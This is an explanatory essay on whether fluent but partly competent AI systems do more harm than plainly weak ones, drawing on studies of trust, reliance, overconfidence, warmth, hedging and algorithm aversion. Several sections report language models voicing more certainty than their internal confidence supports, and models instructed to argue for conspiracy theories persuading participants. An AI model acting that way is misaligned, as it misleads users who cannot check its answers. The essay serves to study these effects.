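# Is a fluent but partly competent AI system more dangerous than a plainly weak one?

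## What is being compared, and how harm is counted

The harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system's mistakes depends partly on its users. They may notice a mistake and correct it, or may never have asked the system at all. A more accurate system therefore does not necessarily do less harm, because people may use it for more things and check it less. Automation researchers studied this problem in cockpits, ships and factories well before today's chatbots. The language models behind those chatbots make it more pressing, because they write smooth, confident prose whether or not the content is true.

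Some systems fail obviously. In 2011 an early language model, given the words "The meaning of life is", continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then produced ungrammatical nonsense. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) compares that passage with the output of later models, and GPT-4's reads like a sensible person's answer. A chatbot running on the 2011 model would embarrass its owner, but a patient would probably not change a dose on its advice.

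AI Overviews are the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. The startup Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches in an analysis for The New York Times, whose story ran in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi found 85% of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, though Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. The wrong answers look just like the correct ones. One summary linked to three web pages as its sources but gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, which was a year late. The answers also became harder to check over the same months, as the share of correct answers linking to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

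### Two claims that can come apart

One respondent quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, worried that generative AI systems are "nearly accurate so the stakeholders lose their sense of suspicion over time". This is one expert's comment, not a finding, and it resembles two claims that need separate evidence.

The trust claim is that users' trust follows how fluent and confident a system sounds more closely than how often it is right. The intermediate-peak claim is that total harm first rises and then falls as capability (the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do) grows, so that a middling system does the most damage. The trust claim could be entirely true even if there is no such peak, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

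Here is how. Mahowald and colleagues found that grammatical, natural-looking English arrived early, with models about the size of GPT-2, and then levelled off, while reasoning and knowledge of the world improved later and less evenly. Suppose every model since then has sounded equally expert and people have trusted them all equally. Then people use each new model as much as the last and check it as little, errors become rarer, and harm falls with every release. The most harmful fluent system is simply the least competent one. (One could call that model "intermediate", since the gibberish models came before it, but then the peak lies at the very bottom of the range that anyone now uses.)

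Harm can also peak at partial competence when no human trust is involved. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) had language models take over tasks along with a correct note and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. In one model family, the second-smallest model lost 19 percentage points of accuracy compared with starting afresh, the smallest lost nothing on balance, and the larger ones gained. In another family, the smallest model also lost accuracy, so there was no peak, and models above a certain size mostly avoided this loss.

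### Fluency, trust and reliance

Fluency is how smooth, clear and natural a system's language is, whether or not what it says is true. Competence is how often the system is right, or succeeds, on the tasks people actually give it. Mahowald and colleagues draw a similar line between "formal" competence, which is command of the rules and patterns of a language, and "functional" competence, which is the ability to do things in the world with it. They describe inferring good thinking from good language as an understandable fallacy, since until recently the only fluent speakers anyone met were people, who can think. A plainly weak system fails often, in ways an ordinary user can easily see. A partly competent system is right often enough that people use it, but still makes errors that matter.

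Trust in a system is different from reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of going along with the output. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a tired student may copy an answer from a chatbot they don't much trust. A survey of how much people trust an AI system therefore doesn't measure what they do with its answers. Overreliance is also a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting wrong output or handing over a decision inappropriately, such as when a programmer accepts suggested code with a security hole in it.

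People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the first misuse and the second disuse, which often follows too many false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines misuse as relying on an aid when the person would have done better to ignore it, and disuse as ignoring an aid when the person would have done better to rely on it. By these definitions, ignoring a chatbot that is too weak to be useful is good judgement.

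They also measured both misuse, which is following the aid when it is wrong, and disuse, which is rejecting it when it is right. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, roughly half of which contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid then indicated whether a soldier was present, and the participant decided. Participants erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Misuse was more likely than disuse whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate, though participants were told its accuracy only early on. In related studies, the team had participants decide before they saw the aid's answer, and later choose whether their own decisions or the aid's would earn them a reward. Even among those who had learned that the aid far outperformed them, 81% chose their own. The same sort of aid produced misuse under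 one arrangement and disuse under the other, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone determines how people treat a system.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The confidence may be the system's own or the user's confidence in the system, and the two can differ a good deal. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models' internal probabilities with the beliefs of people who read only the models' explanations. The readers tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

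Good calibration alone would not catch errors. A user who correctly believes that an assistant is right nine times in ten still cannot tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which particular answers are wrong. In one of its scenarios, the confidence signal was well calibrated, but using it to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the correct answers.

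### The harm identity

With these terms in hand, the harm from a system's errors breaks into five factors:

H = N × u × e × m × s

N is the number of eligible decisions, those for which people could use the system, and u is the share for which they do use it. The error rate e is the share of those uses in which the output is wrong. The missed-error share m is the share of those errors that nobody catches before someone acts on them, and s is the average harm from a missed error. Total harm equals N × u × e × m × s by definition, as long as each factor after N is measured only on the cases that the previous factor counts. A benchmark score, for instance, gives the wrong e if people ask the system harder questions than the benchmark contains.

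AI Overviews show how much the later factors matter. Oumi estimated that they give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on an error rate of about one in ten and Google's more than five trillion searches a year. This estimate covers N, u and e but leaves out m and s. It apparently sets u to 1, as if a summary answered every search. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, it replied that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi caught the error because a newspaper headline about the death appeared directly below the answer. Most readers would probably miss the mistaken museum date, but it would harm almost none of them.

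Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a close relative of the last three factors. Their expected loss per decision is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. They apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update revived some dormant code. With a failure probability of 0.98, a 0.9 chance that failure becomes harm, and $500 million at stake, the product is close to the real loss. Better oversight, which they suppose would cut the 0.9 to 0.15, would bring it down to about $74 million. Better testing, which they suppose would cut the 0.98 to 0.1, would bring it down to $45 million. (They worked the 0.98 backwards from the loss itself, so the case illustrates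 the formula and does not test it.)

Their framework treats the failure probability as independent of the level of automation, so an organisation can work on accuracy and oversight separately. Anyone who expects harm to peak at intermediate competence has to doubt that the two stay separate in practice. On that view, a fall in e raises u and m, because people use a better system more often and check its output less closely.

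### Three invented systems

In this example, harm is the number of missed errors in 1,000 decisions, with each missed error counted as equally harmful. All the numbers that follow are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

Out of 1,000 decisions, people use the plainly weak system for 5%, or 50. It is wrong 40% of the time and people miss 20% of its errors, so they miss 4 of its 20 errors. People use the partly competent system for 60% of decisions, or 600. It is wrong only 10% of the time, but people miss 70% of its errors, so they miss 42 of 60. People use the strong system for 95% of decisions and miss 95% of its errors, but it is wrong only 1% of the time, so they miss about 9 errors.

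| System | Share used (u) | Error rate (e) | Missed-error share (m) | Missed errors | Change if unaided people err 5% of the time | Change if unaided people err 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly weak | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | +1.5 | −3.5 |
| Partly competent | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 42 | +12 | −48 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | about 9 | about −38 | about −133 |

The partly competent system does about ten times as much total harm here as the weak one because people use it twelve times as often. Per use, it lets through slightly fewer errors (7 in 100, compared with 8 in 100 for the weak system). Which system is more dangerous therefore depends on whether harm is counted per use or across a society.

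The peak also depends on u and m differing enough between systems to outweigh the falling error rate. If all three systems had the same u of 0.60 and the same m of 0.70, as if people trusted them equally for their fluent prose, the missed errors would come to 168, 42 and about 4. The trust claim would hold in full, but the weak system would be the worst.

### Gross harm and net harm

The missed errors in the table measure gross harm, which is all the harm from a system's uncaught errors. People also make errors without AI, and net harm subtracts the harm they would have caused on the same decisions. Net harm is close to what risk managers call marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use marginal risk to judge AI models whose weights are widely available against existing technologies. The *International AI Safety Report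 2026* (2026) notes that some companies describe their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, with a baseline that may include existing AI models. The choice of baseline matters because a new model can add no harm compared with last year's model and still cause more harm than people working alone.

The baseline for the three invented systems is people working alone. The comparison assumes that whoever catches an error corrects it, and that an unaided error does as much harm as a missed one. A system therefore adds harm when e × m, its rate of missed errors per use, exceeds the rate at which unaided people err. If people err 5% of the time, the 50 decisions that go to the weak system would have produced 2.5 errors without it, so its 4 missed errors are a net increase of 1.5. The partly competent system replaces 30 human errors with 42 of its own, an increase of 12. The strong system replaces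 47.5 human errors with about 9, preventing about 38.

If unaided people err 15% of the time, all three systems reduce harm, with the partly competent one preventing 48 errors and the weak one 3.5. If people err 7.5% of the time, the weak system would add a little harm and the partly competent one would still reduce it. The same assistant could therefore increase harm when used by a specialist who rarely errs and reduce it when used by someone who would otherwise be guessing.

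The example generously assumes that people correct every error they catch, but this has little effect on the result. If they instead answered afresh and went wrong at their usual rate of 5%, each system's total would rise by less than one error. The assumption that every missed error does equal harm matters far more. People may well give a strong system the decisions with the highest stakes. If each error they missed there did five times as much harm, the strong system's gross harm would be equivalent to about 45 ordinary errors, more than the partly competent system's 42.

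## How wording and tone affect what users believe

Readers are less likely to catch an error if they believe the answer, and they often have little to judge it by except the text. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overviews presented an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. Most readers know enough to reject that claim. If the question is about a drug interaction or a tax rule, they may know too little to judge the content, so they judge the writing instead.

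### How style turns into a judgement of accuracy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two medicines together. The reply is grammatical and well organised, so nothing makes the reader pause. It gives its conclusion without a "probably" or "as far as I know", which the reader takes as a sign of knowledge. Its several paragraphs suggest that there was plenty of knowledge to draw on, and its friendly tone suggests goodwill. It mentions the reader's own age and dose, so it looks like advice on their particular case. The reader may feel quite sure of the answer without having checked any of the facts in it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, describe an earlier study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

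It is fairly sensible to infer a person's competence from their wording and tone. Someone who writes clearly and at length about drug interactions has probably studied them, because bluffing for several paragraphs is hard. A colleague who is always certain and often wrong gets a reputation for it. A doctor who asks about your age and dose has at least thought about you. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge.

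Language models can very easily produce clear, friendly, detailed prose. A cue like this is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a human adviser is right half the time and sounds confident in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are confident and right and 20 are confident and wrong, so a confident answer is right two-thirds of the time. Now suppose a chatbot is also right half the time but sounds confident in 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. Its confident answers are right only half the time, so anyone who trusts them as much as the adviser's will overrate their accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

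Fluency helps users compare systems, since the model that produced gibberish in 2011 deserved less trust than its successors. But it is much less useful for judging which of a system's answers are right.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes one word after another, so once it has given an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it.

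### Eloquent and wrong against curt and right

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands independently varied an AI system's fluency (high or low) and whether it hallucinated, meaning it presented false statements as fact. Users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

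This tie suggests that users rewarded eloquence about as much as they penalized errors. If they had noticed none of the errors, the eloquent system should have won on style. Both effects could also have been close to zero, with users hardly distinguishing the systems at all. Comparing eloquent and curt versions of a correct system would show which explanation is right. If both effects were real, users did care about accuracy, but good prose was enough to offset the errors. That is worrying, though the trust claim would predict a win for the eloquent system, not a tie. The result also concerns how users rated the systems, not how much they relied on them.

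The reverse test keeps the prose equally good and varies whether the claims it argues for are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. Across several leading models, the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. The models could raise belief in the conspiracy substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the models that argued for it as more informative and more collaborative.

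Costello and colleagues also found signs that content matters. Large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections could undo the effect of arguing for it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Its prose was presumably just as fluent under that instruction, so the false claims themselves must have accounted for much of the persuasion.

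### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how the length of an explanation affects whether users believe the answer. Their 301 participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of each model's internal confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

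Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same measure and questions, so the explanations failed to convey useful information the models had about their own errors. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did no better at judging the models' answers on it.

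In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. Some participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", about nine words in all. Participants' confidence rose with length. The Bayes factor for long over short explanations was 25, so the data were 25 times more likely if length made a difference than if it made none. The extra length did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare phrase, a difference that was probably due to chance.

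This is almost entirely an effect of style, because the extra text makes readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is limited to questions that were multiple-choice or had answers of a few words, and to models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models may be more or less overconfident. Participants also had no stake in the answers they judged.

### Warmth and conversation

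Participants in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar were more likely to find false health information credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The answers were written in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one.

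Liao and Sundar attribute this partly to the "negative machine heuristic", the common belief that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. A conversational style seems to weaken that belief. Sundar adds that the reply is so specific to the user's question that it "seems very tailored". Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or would raise belief in a true answer just as much.

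Yazan and colleagues varied both the chatbot's accuracy and its tone. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed the right answer to three of them and a wrong answer to the other three. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, while others saw a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. The warm answers reworded the neutral ones without changing the facts.

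Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds that participants would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The researchers emphasize this result, but the estimated effect when the chatbot was right is almost as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). This suggests that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. That would also explain why warmth had no significant effect on how many questions they got right overall.

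Warmth increased agreement with the chatbot but did not significantly lower participants' accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one, and agreeing with the chatbot may have lowered accuracy only slightly. The difference in warmth was also modest, as participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the supposedly neutral one 4.78.

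A button on each page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether they looked the answer up. Neither did the correctness of its answer, so the wrong answers apparently didn't make people suspicious. The best predictor of agreement was how hard participants thought the question was for a chatbot. They seem to have judged the question more than the answer, and often badly, because those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot also rejected correct answers.

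Other experiments on tone have produced conflicting results. In the earlier work that Yazan and colleagues review, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept chatbots. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to believe false answers. Politeness, warmth and a conversational manner are different things, and a friendly tone may also make people comfortable enough to disagree. The evidence that warmth causes misplaced belief is weaker than the evidence on length.

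### Whether "I'm not sure" helps

Hedged wording lowers users' belief in an answer. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin each explanation by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Each step down in expressed certainty lowered participants' confidence, for all three models and both types of question, with Bayes factors above 100. This is strong evidence that the wording caused the drop, because the researchers attached each phrase to the same questions about equally often.

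That design also helps to show whether a hedge makes people doubt wrong answers in particular or every answer it accompanies. The phrases had no connection with whether the answer was right, yet "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Participants remained close to guessing when they tried to tell the two apart.

A general discount can still help if it falls on the doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this after the experiment by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a reader with no knowledge of the subject can hardly do better at this than the model's internal confidence, which scored only 75% to 78%.

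The matched wording gave participants a fair idea of which answers to distrust, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions and could consult other sources. First-person hedges in the AI's answers reduced overreliance and made participants more accurate. Accuracy can rise only if people correct more wrong answers than they abandon right ones, so the hedges did more good than harm. They did not make the system worth using, however, because participants with AI answers checked less and did worse overall than those without any, according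 to Yazan and colleagues.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Explanations increased people's reliance on the model. Self-contradictory explanations and links to sources both reduced their reliance on wrong answers. A contradiction is a useful warning because it is more likely in a wrong answer than in a right one, while a smooth explanation is not much evidence either way.

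General warnings have had mixed results. In an experiment with 419 people, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) found that a warning about hallucinations made false text seem less accurate without significantly changing how people saw genuine text. But when Liao and Sundar showed participants a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, the icon alone did not make them more sceptical. They gave other participants a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply. Some had to click it before they could continue, while others could ignore it. Trust fell only among those who clicked. Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of an optional button.

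### When any answer will do

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that varied whether people could get an AI answer, whereas the experiments discussed so far varied how an answer reads. In total, 3,132 participants tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and they could always decline to answer.

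The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Some stronger models were often right on all but the hardest question. Using a model that was almost always wrong avoids a problem in much research on reliance, which is that following good advice is sensible. In the first experiment, participants could query the live model. In the later ones, they saw answers it had produced earlier. These appeared on request, except in the fifth experiment, where they appeared automatically.

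People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In the second, the share fell from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

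| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth (automatic advice) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fifth (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

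Without payment, people who had the AI were right about a third as often as people who did not. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

In the unpaid groups of the fourth experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. Those with the AI got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional errors, 30 correspond to questions that people would otherwise have declined, and 17 to questions that they would otherwise have got right. The 30 matter for net harm because the comparison of three invented systems assumed that a person without AI would make the decision anyway and sometimes err. Here, many people would have made no decision, so a system that led them to answer instead of saying "I don't know"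 added errors where they would have made none.

The 17 lost correct answers are also surprising, because participants dropped answers that they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

The experiments do not test whether fluent wording made people less likely to say "I don't know", because no group received the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant prose. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Long explanations can't have been responsible, because the model was told to answer briefly. People may simply have trusted the AI, or having any answer on the screen may have made it feel easier to commit to one. The researchers leave both possibilities open. They also note that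 nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

Paying participants helped somewhat. Paid participants who could choose whether to ask the AI did so less often, for 4.93 questions out of six instead of 5.44 in the third experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. In all three experiments, participants with AI advice got more questions right when they were paid. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline to answer, but found no sign of this. The payments were small, and larger ones might do more. Paid participants who saw advice automatically still got only 14% of the questions right and about 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, they would lose roughly 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for paid participants who had no AI.

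## What users learn from an AI system's right and wrong answers

Each participant in Liao and Sundar's experiment asked the health chatbot one question, so none of them could learn how often it was wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year might learn this. If regular users notice mistakes and adjust, their trust should eventually match the system's competence, however well it writes, and the trust claim would hold mainly for beginners. Good evidence supports part of this objection.

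### Feedback changes trust

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. Participants guessed whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% in earlier tests and gave others no score, but everyone saw the same predictions. People switched to the model's answer more often when the stated score was high. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants that the model had been right 80% of the time so far. After that, the stated score accounted for 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1%.

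Another of their experiments, with 1,042 people, varied the accuracy shown on that screen. The model was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases and gave every group the same predictions for the last 20. People who had seen a better record followed the model more often, whether the researchers had advertised it as 50% or 90% accurate. Seeing the track record weakened the effect of the advertised score but did not remove it. That score, rather like an expert tone, is a cue from outside the answers.

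A convincing explanation may not make users trust an inaccurate system. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found that a classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the faithfulness of its explanations did. When they ranked their systems by trust, no system from a less accurate group ranked above one from a more accurate group.

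Yin and colleagues' participants saw the model's accuracy on screen. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people had to learn how reliable the system was from one answer at a time. They saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then found out whether it was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. The system was normally right 70% of the time and tended to show higher confidence when it was right.

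For one group, the 11th to 15th answers were all wrong, each with confidence of at least 70%. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only the normal pattern. The system went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions, but the group earned only 4.0 cents per question on them, compared with 5.2 cents for people who saw only the normal pattern. In a version that varied the number of confident errors, one error had no clear effect, and seven or nine errors reduced bets no more than five did. After five errors, bets had still not recovered by the last 20 questions.

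This result counts somewhat against the trust claim, since the system's confident manner did not preserve people's trust once they had seen it fail. The experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from that of five errors in a row, because no group saw five wrong answers in a row given with low confidence. It also shows how much feedback the objection requires. Participants learned whether the system was right within seconds of every bet, while someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may find out a year later or never.

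### Algorithm aversion

People can also adjust too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. In its first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done, while a statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one, while others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both or did neither. Participants then chose whether their own answers or the model's would determine their bonus for ten paid forecasts.

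People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The result held in all four studies that made this comparison, including two in which the human forecasters' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a human perform saw the model do better. In three of the four comparisons, even these people were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had never watched it. Watching a human make larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

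If people treated chatbots this way, a partly competent system would lose most of its users before it did much damage. Visible errors would reduce u in the harm identity, the share of decisions for which people use the system. Gross harm would fall, but net harm could rise if people went back to judging badly on their own.

The reaction to chatbots may be weaker because users can edit an answer, ask again or keep only the useful part. In the admissions studies, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

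Participants in a recent experiment with a generative tool did react more mildly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

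If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after the best record, 35 after the middle one and 25 after the worst. Its value would have fallen by 20 cents from best to worst, but bids fell by only 6. Participants undervalued the good tool a great deal and the bad one only a little. They had to write their own descriptions, so they may have expected less success than they had watched, but this would hardly explain why their bids changed so little.

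Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people revise their expectations of an AI assistant after seeing whether it was right. In each of 30 trials, 240 participants chose whether to do a task themselves or leave it to a simulated assistant. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right. The researchers had asked them beforehand how much a right or wrong answer would change their minds, and used this to calculate how much a perfectly consistent person would revise the estimate. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half that amount.

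People may abandon an algorithm after seeing it err and still change their beliefs too slowly, if a small change of belief is enough to decide a choice between two options. In the first admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's, about the same as their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Chatbot users often have no human alternative at hand, so the same loss of confidence may have much less effect.

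### The emergency robot

People may also rely on a system after seeing it fail. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice on the way. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

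*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot guide, though half had just watched it perform badly. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The robot directed them with lights and pointing arms, so fluent language played no part in their decision to follow it. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure.

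The experiment was small, most of the volunteers were students, and some may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger. Its result also conflicts with earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The question is still unsettled. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that some studies find that trust depends on a robot's performance, while others find that people quickly come to overtrust automated systems. Alan Wagner, who helped run the 2016 experiment, still maintained in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots, but he was summarizing his own group's work, not an independent replication.

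### Learning about the wrong task

The speed-dating model did one job, so its record in the first half was a good guide to the second. A language model may write excellent emails but bad legal citations, so its users have to decide which of its past successes and failures are relevant to their current task.

Users seem to form an impression of an AI system that partly carries over from one task to another. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, each participant did three tasks in random order with a simulated assistant, which was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants whose belief about the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, or about 4 by a simpler method of estimation.

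The researchers treat any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since one assistant gave all the answers and skill at one task is usually some evidence of skill at another. But users can't easily tell how strong that evidence is. In this experiment, someone who went from pictures to grammar would have started out too optimistic.

Distrust also spreads from one type of question to another. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a version of their betting game with both trivia and mathematics questions, and put the confident errors in only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over.

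### The human generalisation function

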